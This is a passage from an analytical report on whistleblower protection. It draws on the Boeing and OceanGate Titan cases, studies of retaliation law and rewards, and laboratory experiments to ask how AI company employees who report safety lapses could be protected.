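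Seven years later, Barnett's case still had not reached trial before a Labor Department judge. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, he could have taken the delayed case to a jury. He was in Charleston to give evidence in March 2024 when he was found dead, and the police concluded that he had killed himself. His family blamed Boeing in a wrongful-death lawsuit, which the company settled in 2025. The settlement did not establish whether Boeing had retaliated against him.

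In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told the *New York Times* and then a Senate subcommittee that workers had not properly filled tiny gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage, which could weaken the aircraft over time. He said that managers had told him not to cause delays, excluded him from meetings, threatened him and moved him to another aircraft programme. Boeing called the claims about the 787 inaccurate, pointed to its fatigue tests and said that it prohibited retaliation. The newspaper interview was probably not a protected disclosure, just as the auditors' disclosures to the press were not protected in *Tides v. Boeing*. Reports to the FAA and Congress are more likely to be protected.

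An expert panel that Congress required in the 2020 act provides better evidence about the company as a whole. It reported in February 2024 after reviewing thousands of pages of documents and interviewing more than 250 people. Some Boeing employees approve designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their unit to reduce interference by managers, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and furloughs. Other employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up and had more work to do.

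The panel found opportunities for retaliation and fear of it, but did not measure how often it happened. A later case suggests that the pressure was real. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had judged that the plane did not meet the standards. The FAA could act on that pressure without waiting for the unit member to lose a job and sue.

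### David Lochridge and the Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the Titan, a submersible with an unusual carbon-fibre hull, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, inspected the vessel as it neared completion. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he said that nobody should use the submersible until the company had dealt with them.

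According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Lochridge spent two hours on 19 January arguing to chief executive Stockton Rush and other managers that the hull needed more tests. Rush recorded the meeting. On 23 January OceanGate dismissed Lochridge in a letter that cited the safety dispute more plainly than companies usually do, saying that he and Rush had reached "an impasse" over the hull.

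Lochridge complained to OSHA on 6 February under the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects maritime workers who report safety violations. In June OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had breached a confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA. The OSHA investigator later told the Coast Guard that the lawsuit had been a "big red flag". But he had a large backlog, and OSHA never began the investigation itself, although both sides had sent in their evidence.

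Many states let defendants ask a court for early dismissal of a lawsuit meant to punish them for speaking to the government. Washington had no such law between 2015, when its supreme court struck down the old one, and 2021, when legislators replaced it. Lochridge withdrew his OSHA complaint in December 2018. He cited the emotional toll of the legal battle and the lack of progress, and said he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end. An OSHA spreadsheet recorded the case as "Settled Other", so OSHA's tables of outcomes presumably include it among the settlements, which the agency counts as positive for the worker.

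On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way to the *Titanic*, killing Rush and the four other people on board. GeekWire quotes Lochridge as saying that OSHA "let us down."

Lochridge had inspected Titan's first hull, which OceanGate replaced after finding a large crack in it in 2019. The second hull was the one that imploded. His list of defects therefore did not predict the accident, but his demand for proper testing was relevant to both hulls. The Coast Guard blamed the implosion mainly on inadequate design, testing and maintenance. It also listed as a primary cause that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. An engineering director who refused to approve the planned 2019 expedition lost his job that July, and the post was vacant during the company's last dives.

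### How the warning got lost

The Coast Guard was responsible for judging the submersible's safety, so OSHA had to pass on Lochridge's warning. On 26 February 2018, the OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer who had previously handled such cases. The Coast Guard concluded from a forensic examination that the message never arrived, although the same officer had received and forwarded similar emails before and after it. Lochridge testified that he had not contacted the Coast Guard himself about the hull.

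The Coast Guard called the lack of a timely OSHA investigation, together with poor communication between the two agencies, a missed opportunity. It thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its *Titanic* plans. That is uncertain, because Rush had ignored many other warnings and was already avoiding regulation. The Coast Guard also had a stake in this judgment, since it was one of the two agencies that had failed to communicate, but it acknowledged that a later list of OSHA cases reached the right officer and prompted no action.

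gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* reports that the board recommended a formal agreement between the two agencies on who handles such complaints. That should help if another email goes missing. It would not by itself give OSHA more investigators.

### What AI lacks

The next table compares the three sectors with frontier AI in the United States.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Aircraft manufacturing | Titan | Frontier AI |
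|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or certificate | Required | Required | Operated without one | Not required |
| Government inspectors on site | Permanently at operating plants | At major factories, with some checks delegated to company staff | None | None permanently |
| Written safety standards | Detailed and binding | Detailed and binding | Available, but OceanGate avoided them | Mostly companies' own frameworks, binding in California |
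| Safety regulator can penalise retaliation | Yes | Yes | No effective action | No federal AI regulator |

The Titan is the closest match to AI. It was a new kind of product whose maker considered the existing rules a poor fit, and no authority had certified it. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), lists insufficient US regulations and voluntary guidance among the safety problems. The comparison has limits, because AI companies publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models. But an AI engineer who loses her job after warning about an untested model would face many of Lochridge's problems, including an overloaded OSHA and uncertainty about which agency could act on the danger.

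Suppose the invented engineer worked at a reactor, and her company had skipped a required test of an emergency pump. She could tell one of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant and can examine its records. The inspector could find the missing test during what looked like a routine check, and her manager might never know that anyone had spoken. If he found out and dismissed her, she could point to the written requirement for the test, as Richard Green did with his aircraft parts.

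If a regulator unexpectedly asked an AI company about one particular test, the question would suggest that someone had talked. Regular inspections would make such questions routine. They may be the most useful practice AI could borrow from nuclear power, because they would protect workers before any retaliation occurred.

A regulator, inspectors and detailed standards are not enough to make workers feel safe reporting problems. Boeing had all three, and its staff still feared retaliation. Part of the problem was that the regulator delegated some of its checks to Boeing's own employees, who depended on the company for their pay. An AI regulator with too few specialists might be tempted to do the same.

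Detailed standards would also be harder to write for AI. Engineers know fairly well what pressure a pump must withstand, but AI researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe, and a rule written this year could soon require the wrong test. A regulator could begin with narrower requirements, such as making companies keep records of every safety test and give inspectors access to them. Those requirements would have been enough to reveal the engineer's skipped test.

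A confidential reporting system like NASA's would be quicker to set up, because it needs no agreed standard of safety. But it would work less well at a few AI companies than across hundreds of airlines and airports. If NASA removes a pilot's name and flight number from a report about a confusing runway sign, thousands of people could have written it. A report about a skipped test at an AI company could identify its author even without a name, as can happen with anonymous reports to the AI Office. The FAA's promise of immunity is also valuable to pilots because the agency could otherwise suspend their licences, but AI engineers don't have licences.

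## Studies of what happens when the law changes

When one state starts protecting workers who report dangers and its neighbour does not, researchers can estimate the law's effect by comparing the two states. This is a natural experiment, a study that compares workers affected by a change in law with workers who are not. Such studies can detect dismissals and accidents that a law prevented, which do not appear in complaint records.

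### How the comparison works

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 workers in one state suffer a serious injury each year. The state bans retaliation, and the rate falls to 6. In a neighbouring state without a ban, the rate falls from 5 to 4 over the same years.

The neighbour's injury rate fell by 20% without a ban, so the first state's rate would probably have fallen from 10 to 8 anyway. It fell to 6, so the ban prevented two of those eight injuries, or 25%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Someone who looked only at the first state would credit the ban with the full 40% fall. Comparing the two states only after the ban, at 6 injuries against 4, might suggest that it had made work more dangerous.

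The method assumes that both rates would have fallen by the same proportion without the ban. That would be wrong if the first state's rate was already falling faster, or if the state hired more safety inspectors in the same year. It would also be wrong if legislators passed the ban after an unusually deadly year, because injuries would probably have fallen back to normal anyway.

Other problems can hide a real effect. A national company might respond to the ban by changing its rules everywhere, which would also reduce injuries in the neighbouring state. Workers who feel safer may also report injuries they used to conceal, so the recorded rate could rise even as the workplace improved.

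### Fewer injuries after courts restricted firing

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) studies the public-policy exception to at-will employment. This judge-made rule helped Richard Green in California but not George Geary in Pennsylvania. Only California recognised it in 1970, but 15 states did by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Courts also extended it to whistleblowers and to workers who claimed workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work.

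The study measured injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA must carry out when an accident kills a worker or puts at least three in hospital. These records ran from 1979 to 2005, but began later in states that run their own safety programmes. As a check, the study used counts of workplace deaths that states had sent to the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, since 1970.

Adopting the exception reduced injuries by 12.8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 20%. The estimate from death records was almost the same, although they covered different years and a different mix of states. In the most demanding analysis, which compared states within the same region and allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimate was 10.6% and the margin of error just included zero.

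Between 1980 and 1994, the share of American employees working in states with the exception rose from 39% to 84%, and the rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 41%. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the exception explains about 14% of that fall, and their article in an economics journal (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) gives the same figure.

The timing supports their interpretation. Before adoption, injury rates in adopting states did not diverge from those elsewhere. They dropped within about a year of adoption and stayed lower for at least five years. The date of adoption depends partly on luck, because a court can create the exception only when a suitable case reaches it, whereas legislators may act in response to a disaster. Bird and Smythe (2008), whom Johnson and colleagues cite, found that neither political nor economic conditions predicted when states adopted the exception.

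Johnson and colleagues also checked for other explanations. Deaths outside work did not fall when a state adopted the exception, as they might have if life there had become safer in general. The share of jobs in manufacturing hardly changed, so dangerous work had probably not moved elsewhere. Better reporting of injuries is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the exception look less effective than it was.

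### What the injury results leave open

The exception protected both workers who claimed compensation and workers who reported hazards, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. When more injured workers claim compensation, the employer's insurance premiums usually rise, which gives it a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody reports a hazard. Part of the 12.8% is probably due to those claims rather than to whistleblowing.

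State legislators often protected whistleblowers and workers who claimed compensation in separate laws, so the effects of protecting each group can be estimated separately. Statutes protecting whistleblowers appeared to reduce injuries by between 5% and 11%, depending on the model, but had no clear effect on deaths. Statutes protecting workers who claimed compensation had no detectable effect. Protecting whistleblowers may have mattered more, but the compensation statutes also tended to carry the lowest penalties, which could explain the difference.

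The statutes reduced injuries less than the exception did, and Johnson and colleagues think penalties explain the difference. A worker dismissed in breach of the exception can seek punitive damages, while most of the statutes allow only compensation. The statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than the others. S. 1792, the pending AI bill, falls in between because it would allow double back pay but not punitive damages.

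Statutes can also fail workers they seem meant to protect. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes two Ohio workers, Blackburn and Esposito, who warned their employer about a danger to patients. The employer fired Esposito and allegedly fired Blackburn. Their claim under Ohio's whistleblower statute failed before trial.

In the fullest model, the exception reduced injuries by about 23% at unionised workplaces but by only 1% at others. The non-union estimate is imprecise, and the data would also fit a fall or a rise of more than 10%. In a simpler model, injuries fell by about 12% at non-union workplaces, though this could be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims. AI companies have few unionised staff, so a new law might change little unless someone else did this.

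Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate their tips. SB 53 requires employers to post notices of workers' rights, which is an inexpensive way to address the first problem but does not address the second.

Protection from lawsuits may matter as well as protection from being fired. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and colleagues, studied anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts dismiss some lawsuits early. Washington had no such law when OceanGate sued David Lochridge. The study compared workplaces of the same company in different states. Injuries fell at workplaces in states that adopted an anti-SLAPP law, and fell further where the law was stronger. Comparing sites within one company helps rule out the possibility that more careful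 companies happened to be in the states with these laws.

### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested the link between retaliation and silence by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly for workers, rather than changes to whistleblower law. They counted the safety complaints that employees at each workplace sent to the regulator. Complaints rose after benefits increased, and the effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely.

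This is good evidence that the fear of losing income keeps some workers quiet. Benefits might also have affected complaints in other ways, for example by leading workers to take more risks or employers to become more careless. According to an undated seminar abstract of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, the researchers ruled out an increase in the underlying misconduct.

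Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all baseless. But those totals can rise even if the average complaint gets worse. For example, if inspectors confirm 50 of 100 complaints before the increase and 56 of 130 afterwards, they find six more violations, but the share of complaints they confirm falls from 50% to 43%.

According to the seminar abstract, a law that eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9%. This figure does not appear in the abstract of the finished paper and is best treated as a rough extrapolation, since higher benefits only partly offset the loss of a job. No existing law comes close to eliminating these job losses, given how few retaliation complaints to OSHA succeed.

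Unemployment benefits would replace little of the engineer's $300,000 salary and none of her $2 million in shares. If she would stay silent for the same reason as the workers in this study, a protection that covers her shares is the most likely to change her mind.

### Paying people to report fraud

The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. The Justice Department investigates each lawsuit in secret and decides whether to join it. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012.

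The researchers used three appeals-court decisions that they say made lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country. A 1994 decision limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined, and decisions in 2002 and 2007 raised the amounts that companies might have to pay. Courts in the affected regions then received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The average district received fewer than three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra lawsuit per district every four or five years.

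Dey and colleagues found that the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating, and that the shares of cases it joined and cases that settled each rose by about 3% (apparently percentage points). They take this as a sign that the extra cases had merit, contrary to critics' expectation that rewards attract weak cases. However, the 1994 decision changed the settlement rules directly, so some of the increase may reflect easier deals rather than better evidence. Longer investigations could also mean a longer queue, although the researchers found smaller changes in cases the department had started itself.

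Companies also worry that workers who hope for a reward will go straight to the government. Larger rewards did not noticeably change the share of whistleblowers who first reported internally, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about two percentage points. This result is reassuring, but everyone in the study could already earn a reward, so the study does not show what would happen if a government introduced rewards where none existed.

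### What happened to the people who reported

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004 to see who had exposed them. According to Dey and colleagues' summary, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). They add that, of 17 employee whistleblowers, 82% had been fired, had quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

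That descriptive study covers a small group of people whose cases became known, and it does not compare them with colleagues who stayed silent. A company exposed as a fraud may shrink or collapse, so some of those colleagues probably lost their jobs too.

In a larger sample, Dey and colleagues examined the allegations of 897 whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing under the False Claims Act. Of these, 37% said the company fired them, 16% described harassment and about 20% described no retaliation. Only 6% said the company had opened an internal investigation.

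The researchers found the online career profiles of 89 whistleblowers. On average they were out of work for about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left. The researchers then matched 86 of them with coworkers who had held similar jobs at the same company. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than their coworkers', or about $5,500 to $6,500 less. They were no more likely than their coworkers to divorce or go bankrupt.

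These estimates may understate the losses. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. People whose careers never recovered may also be less likely to keep an online profile.

Dey and colleagues compared the losses with an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. More than four in five whistleblowers received nothing, and the rest received an average of $760,000, typically after about four years. The average reward may exceed the average loss, but most whistleblowers under this scheme would still get no reward to offset their losses.

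### Whether rewards deter fraud

Rewards could also prevent wrongdoing by making managers afraid that someone will report it. This is hard to test for the Dodd-Frank rewards, which the SEC introduced in 2011, because they applied to every American public company at almost the same time. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses differences in state law to create a comparison group. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, 17 states already paid people who reported fraud at companies in which the state pension fund owned shares. If rewards deter fraud, the federal programme should have had less effect on those companies, because their managers already faced the risk that someone would report them for a reward.

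Lee had found this pattern in an earlier dissertation. Exposure to a state law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. After 2011, the probability fell more at companies that the state laws had not affected.

Berger and Lee could not observe undetected fraud, so they used the F-score, which estimates the risk of misstatement from a company's published accounts. A lower score could mean more honest accounts or more skilful deception. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection from retaliation when it created the rewards, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

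### Protection or rewards

None of these researchers compared protection with rewards among the same workers. The evidence for protection is that fewer people were injured when courts restricted firing, and more workers complained when losing a job cost less. The evidence for rewards is that more people sued over fraud and companies' accounts looked less suspicious. The False Claims Act also bans retaliation, so larger rewards supplemented protection rather than replacing it.

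Rewards have an advantage for people with a lot to lose, because an award can exceed anything a retaliation claim would recover, but the fine has to be very large. Suppose the engineer is certain to lose $1.225 million in salary and shares, and has the average False Claims Act whistleblower's 18.5% chance of success and 20% share of the payment. Her expected reward would cover her loss only if a successful report would lead to a payment of at least $33 million.

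Whistleblower awards are a share of the fine, so there is no award if the danger is not yet illegal. Berger and Lee explain that the SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected, and only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. The engineer might qualify if her company had told investors that it ran the skipped test. If it had only released a dangerous model, she would receive nothing, even if her warning saved lives. Protection from retaliation can cover dangers that are not illegal, as New York's law does.

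Even where an AI company can be fined, the worker who reported it may get no share of the fine. SB 53 offers no rewards, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not require governments to reward whistleblowers. A government could instead pay for useful warnings from a fixed budget. Officials would then have to decide what a warning was worth before any harm had occurred, and these studies offer no evidence on how well that would work.

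### How far the results apply to AI

Workers in every industry weigh what they might lose by reporting, so the direction of these results probably carries over to AI companies, though the sizes may not. A factory worker who reports an unguarded machine is often protecting herself, and if it injures her she can claim compensation, which raises her employer's costs. An AI engineer is usually trying to protect strangers, and a chatbot that harms one of them does not raise the company's workers' compensation premiums.

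The complaints about workplace safety also went to a regulator with inspectors and written standards. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI, so better protection for AI workers there could produce more reports without making models safer. The injury results are therefore most relevant to reports made to an authority that can act on them, such as the EU's AI Office or, for breaches of SB 53, the California Attorney General.

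Fraud is also easier to verify than a predicted AI risk. Investigators can see the amount on a false invoice and check whether the company delivered the goods, but even after seeing all the evidence, experts may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Reports that a company skipped a test or misstated a result are more like fraud reports, because documents can settle them.

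Researchers will also struggle to measure the most important outcome, whether a law helps prevent AI catastrophes. Johnson and colleagues could detect a fall of about 13% because serious accidents at work were common. No comparable count exists for AI catastrophes, and counting them would not help if the aim is to prevent the first one.

A study could instead count how often staff report concerns. SB 53 began protecting some safety staff in California in January 2026, and several AI companies also employ people in other states. A researcher could compare reporting rates in each office before and after that date, much as Bozos and colleagues compared workplaces within a company. But the companies would have to share their records, and the comparison would be less clear if a company opened its new reporting channel to every office.

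## Laboratory and field experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can pay people to play managers and workers, change one rule and record everything that follows, including unreported misconduct, which researchers who study real companies can't count. However, most participants risk a few euros rather than a career.

### The decision to report

Most of these experiments model a worker who weighs the good a report might do against what it might cost her. In its simplest form, she reports if

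qG + R > pL

- q is the chance that her report leads someone to stop the danger.
- G is what stopping the danger is worth to her, in money.
- R is the reward she expects, allowing for the chance that she gets nothing.
- p is the amount by which reporting raises her chance of retaliation.
- L is what she would lose if the company retaliated.

Suppose the engineer would lose $1.225 million in salary and shares if she were dismissed, and reporting the skipped test raises her risk of dismissal by ten percentage points. Her expected cost of reporting is $122,500. She would give up $500,000 to stop the model from hurting anyone, and she thinks a report has a 20% chance of stopping it, so the expected good is worth $100,000 to her. Because that is less than her expected cost, she stays silent if no reward is offered.

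A law that halved her added risk would cut the expected cost to $61,250, and she would report. She would also report without the law if she thought the regulator had a 30% chance of acting. But if the law also brought in so many weak reports that the regulator became half as likely to act on hers, the expected good would fall to $50,000, and she would stay silent again.

Few people do this sum explicitly, and someone who reports because she could not live with her silence may care little about q.

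### Protection and false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested legal protection in an experiment with about 650 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. The employer could break a fictitious law to gain 50 points at the bystander's expense. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, and an investigation always revealed the truth. A guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose her wage of 40 points.

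Half of the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them, so the employer wanted to dismiss them whether or not they reported. Without protection, employers dismissed almost all of these employees, 30% of the productive employees who reported, and only 1% of the productive employees who did not. Productive employees therefore lost about 12 points on average by reporting, yet 64% of them were willing to report misconduct.

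The researchers then changed the rule so that employers could not dismiss anyone who had reported, whether or not the report was true. They also tried two stricter rules. The first protected an employee only if the prosecutor investigated her report, and the second only if the investigation found misconduct.

| | No protection | Any report | Investigated reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
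| Would report real misconduct (productive / weaker employees) | 64% / 76% | 89% / 97% | 81% / 90% | 80% / 92% |
| Would file a false report (productive / weaker employees) | 14% / 23% | 38% / 81% | 27% / 72% | 5% / 19% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting every report made employees more willing to report real misconduct, but it increased false reports even more. Under the formula, weaker employees were about to lose their jobs anyway, so they had nothing to lose by reporting, and protection effectively rewarded them with 40 points for doing so.

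With protection, employers did not break the law significantly less often, and 38% of misconduct escaped detection, compared with 29% without protection. More employees reported, but prosecutors ignored more of the reports. Their caution was partly rational, because compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained ten points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. Investigating therefore raised the prosecutor's expected score only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71% were true, but when every report brought protection, only 58% were.

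That does not explain why prosecutors investigated fewer reports when only proven reports brought protection, even though reports were then more reliable than with no protection at all. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that the prosecutors underestimated how reliable the reports were.

### Belief or proof

An earlier version of the same study, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), *Whistle-Blower Protection*, calls protection "belief-based" if it requires only a reasonable belief and "fact-based" if it requires proven misconduct. It favours the fact-based rule more than the later version does, and reports that less misconduct went undetected under that rule. The conclusions differ partly because the earlier version compares the fact-based rule with protection for any report, while the later one compares it with protection for investigated reports, so that only the need for proof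 differs. The later comparison is a cleaner test, and shows far fewer false reports and less misconduct under the fact-based rule, but no better detection of the misconduct that remained.

The experiment leaves out the main reason real laws protect reasonable beliefs. Its employees always knew whether the employer had broken the law, so none of them could make an honest mistake. A real engineer could make one, and under a fact-based rule she would lose her protection. Colleagues who were only 80% sure might say nothing. Even an engineer who was right would have no protection until someone proved it, which could take years.

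The experiment also probably exaggerates how many false reports a law would produce. A report gave the employee complete and immediate job security, and she lost nothing if it was false. Real workers who complain of retaliation rarely win, and someone who invents a danger may find it hard to get another job. Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such consequences would make false reports rarer outside the laboratory.

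In a further test, replacements were no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Protection again raised both true and false reports and made prosecutors less responsive. But this time it also deterred some misconduct. Employers with weaker employees broke the law 32% of the time with protection and 50% without it.

### Hidden costs

Protection might also damage trust between managers and staff. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier and Promann (2025) put 147 students into groups of a manager, an employee and a third party. The manager could embezzle money from the third party, and the employee could report it. The manager could then cooperate with the employee by sending her up to 60 points, which the experimenters tripled and she could share or keep, or he could take up to 30 points from her.

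Immunity prevented the manager from taking anything from an employee who had reported, and anonymity kept him from learning of the report until he had decided whether to cooperate.

| | No protection | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Employees who would file a false report | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
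| Managers who cooperated | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

Embezzlement almost disappeared in this experiment when employees had both protections, whereas misconduct did not fall in the main Hamburg comparison. A likely reason is that every report in this experiment automatically led to an investigation, while in the Hamburg experiment a prosecutor had to decide that a report was worth pursuing.

With both protections, employees filed reports in 58% of cases, but managers embezzled in only 8%, so about six in seven reports were false. A regulator that saw only the reports might conclude that the law had failed, even though it had prevented most of the embezzlement.

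The less obvious drawback is that cooperation fell from 34% with anonymity alone to 17% with both protections. Wallmeier and Promann argue that managers treated an employee's silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, and that when embezzlement stopped, employees could no longer send that signal. Trust based on such silence is not very appealing to protect, and it was also misplaced, because employees who had kept quiet were no more likely to repay the manager's generosity.

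The evidence for the fall in cooperation is also fairly weak. It comes from 19 managers, and immunity always came in the second half of a session, when bad experiences in earlier rounds might already have made managers less generous. But cooperation fell much less when the researchers added immunity without anonymity, so the order of the rounds probably does not explain the whole fall.

### Rewards and public approval

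Bigus and Momsen (2023) report in their review *Whistleblowing* that rewards should, in economic theory, encourage people to expose misconduct, but may have side effects. For example, a reward could make a whistleblower look greedy and so remove the public approval that would otherwise motivate her.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran an experiment with firms of three people and a "public" of six. A manager could break the law in a way that benefited everyone in the firm and harmed the public. Employees could report the manager, who then automatically paid a penalty. Reporting cost the employee money in some sessions, and in others she gained money. In some sessions members of the public could also send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face, and the researchers varied whether the public knew it had been harmed.

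Butler and colleagues found that financial rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, with no substantial evidence that money displaced the wish for approval. Letting the public judge employees increased reporting when the public could see the harm and reduced it when the public could not.

An engineer who reveals that a chatbot has injured children can expect sympathy, but one who reveals a skipped test may have to explain why it matters. If the laboratory result holds outside the lab, keeping the engineer's name out of the news would be more important when she reports a skipped test. However, the experiment represented approval only with a drawing of a face, and a real whistleblower may care much more about her colleagues' opinions than about strangers'.

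Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to illegal conduct at work. Different groups read about different legal incentives: a reward, protection from retaliation, a duty to report or a penalty for staying silent. Rewards mattered most when people did not find the conduct very offensive. When they did, a duty to report could work as well as a reward, and a small payment could discourage them from reporting. Participants were predicting what they would do in an imagined situation, and people may overestimate their willingness to report.

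*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, who argue that rewards above a certain size can reduce reporting. This could happen if large rewards attract weak tips and regulators stop pursuing them, which would lower q for everyone. Field evidence from the False Claims Act shows little sign of this so far.

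### Hiding a report among false ones

A law can lower p by punishing employers that retaliate or by making it harder for them to find out who reported. The obvious way to conceal the worker's identity is to leave their name off the report. But if a regulator investigates only when somebody complains, a manager who learns of an investigation knows that somebody complained.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) propose in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that the regulator sometimes investigate without a report. Suppose 1,000 managers each supervise one worker, and 100 of the workers report misconduct. If the regulator investigates only those 100 managers, each knows his worker reported him. If it also investigates 180 of the other 900 at random, only 100 of the 280 investigated managers, or 36%, have a worker who reported.

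If a manager has threatened to fire his worker when investigators arrive, carrying out the threat now probably means firing someone who kept quiet. The threat also becomes weaker, because a silent worker has a 20% chance of losing her job anyway, so reporting adds 80 percentage points to her risk instead of 100.

The same idea works for surveys. Suppose 1,000 workers answer a yes-or-no question about misconduct, and a computer changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 100 workers truthfully answer "yes", the employer will see about 280 "yes" answers and cannot tell which are real. But anyone who knows the rule can work out x, the share of workers who truthfully answered "yes", by solving x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.28, which gives 10%.

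For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath surveyed workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone. They randomly assigned some workers to ordinary questions about harassment by supervisors and told others that a computer would record some "no" answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint would not prove that a worker had made one. With ordinary questions, fewer than 2% of workers reported physical harassment, and fewer than 2% reported sexual harassment. After subtracting the false complaints, the researchers found that both rates were nearly four times as high in the second group. Reports of threats, which were more common to begin with, rose by about 45%. Building rapport with workers, or not recording their team, made no significant difference.

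Nobody checked the individual answers, so some of the increase could come from workers who misunderstood the procedure or felt freer to exaggerate. But the most sensitive complaints increased the most, which suggests that fear had kept many of these workers quiet.

### Five people who know about the test

Random false reports would protect the engineer less if only five people knew about the skipped test. A computer can change "no" to "yes", but it can't invent a convincing account of how a particular team skipped a test. The method therefore needs a standard question that the company or a regulator asks everyone regularly, such as "Has your team skipped a required safety test this quarter?"

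Her manager may also suspect her already. If she objected to the skipped test in a meeting, he might think there is a 50% chance that she will report it. If he then sees a "yes" beside her name, the same 20% rule leaves him 83% sure that it is real. Adding more false answers would lower that figure, but never below the original 50%. This is a serious limit, because most whistleblowers raise their concerns internally first.

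False alarms would also be common. If five people on a careful team all answered "no", the computer would still have a 67% chance of changing at least one answer to "yes". A regulator could accept that if checking meant looking at a test log for an hour, but not if it meant a six-month investigation.

Routine inspections like those at nuclear plants suit a small team better because they can hide a report without recording false ones. The anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires leaves out the reporter's name but does not hide the report in this way.

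The survey method would be more useful for measuring how common a problem is across the AI industry. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and a true rate of 10%, the false answers would widen the margin of error from about two percentage points to three and a half. That loss of precision seems acceptable if frightened workers answered more honestly. A regulator could use the results to decide whether to investigate, though they would not reveal which company had skipped a test.

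### A few euros and a career

In the Hamburg experiment on protection, an employee who was dismissed in a round lost 40 points, or €2.67. The computer picked only three of the 30 rounds for payment, so a dismissal cost her about 27 cents on average. The engineer could lose more than a million dollars. Laboratory experiments cannot show whether the 64% of productive employees who risked 27 cents would risk that much.

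The student samples are probably a smaller problem. Many AI engineers were students not long ago, and people's tendency to report more when they have less to lose is unlikely to disappear after graduation. But a student who lost her job in one round began the next with a new employer who knew nothing about her, while a dismissed AI engineer might meet the same managers for the rest of her career.

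The garment workers had real jobs and supervisors, so their answers are better evidence of how frightened employees behave. But they were asked about harassment, which many had presumably suffered themselves, and only had to answer over the phone. An engineer who reports a dangerous model has to contact a regulator or journalist herself, explain a technical problem and perhaps hand over documents that only a few people could have copied.
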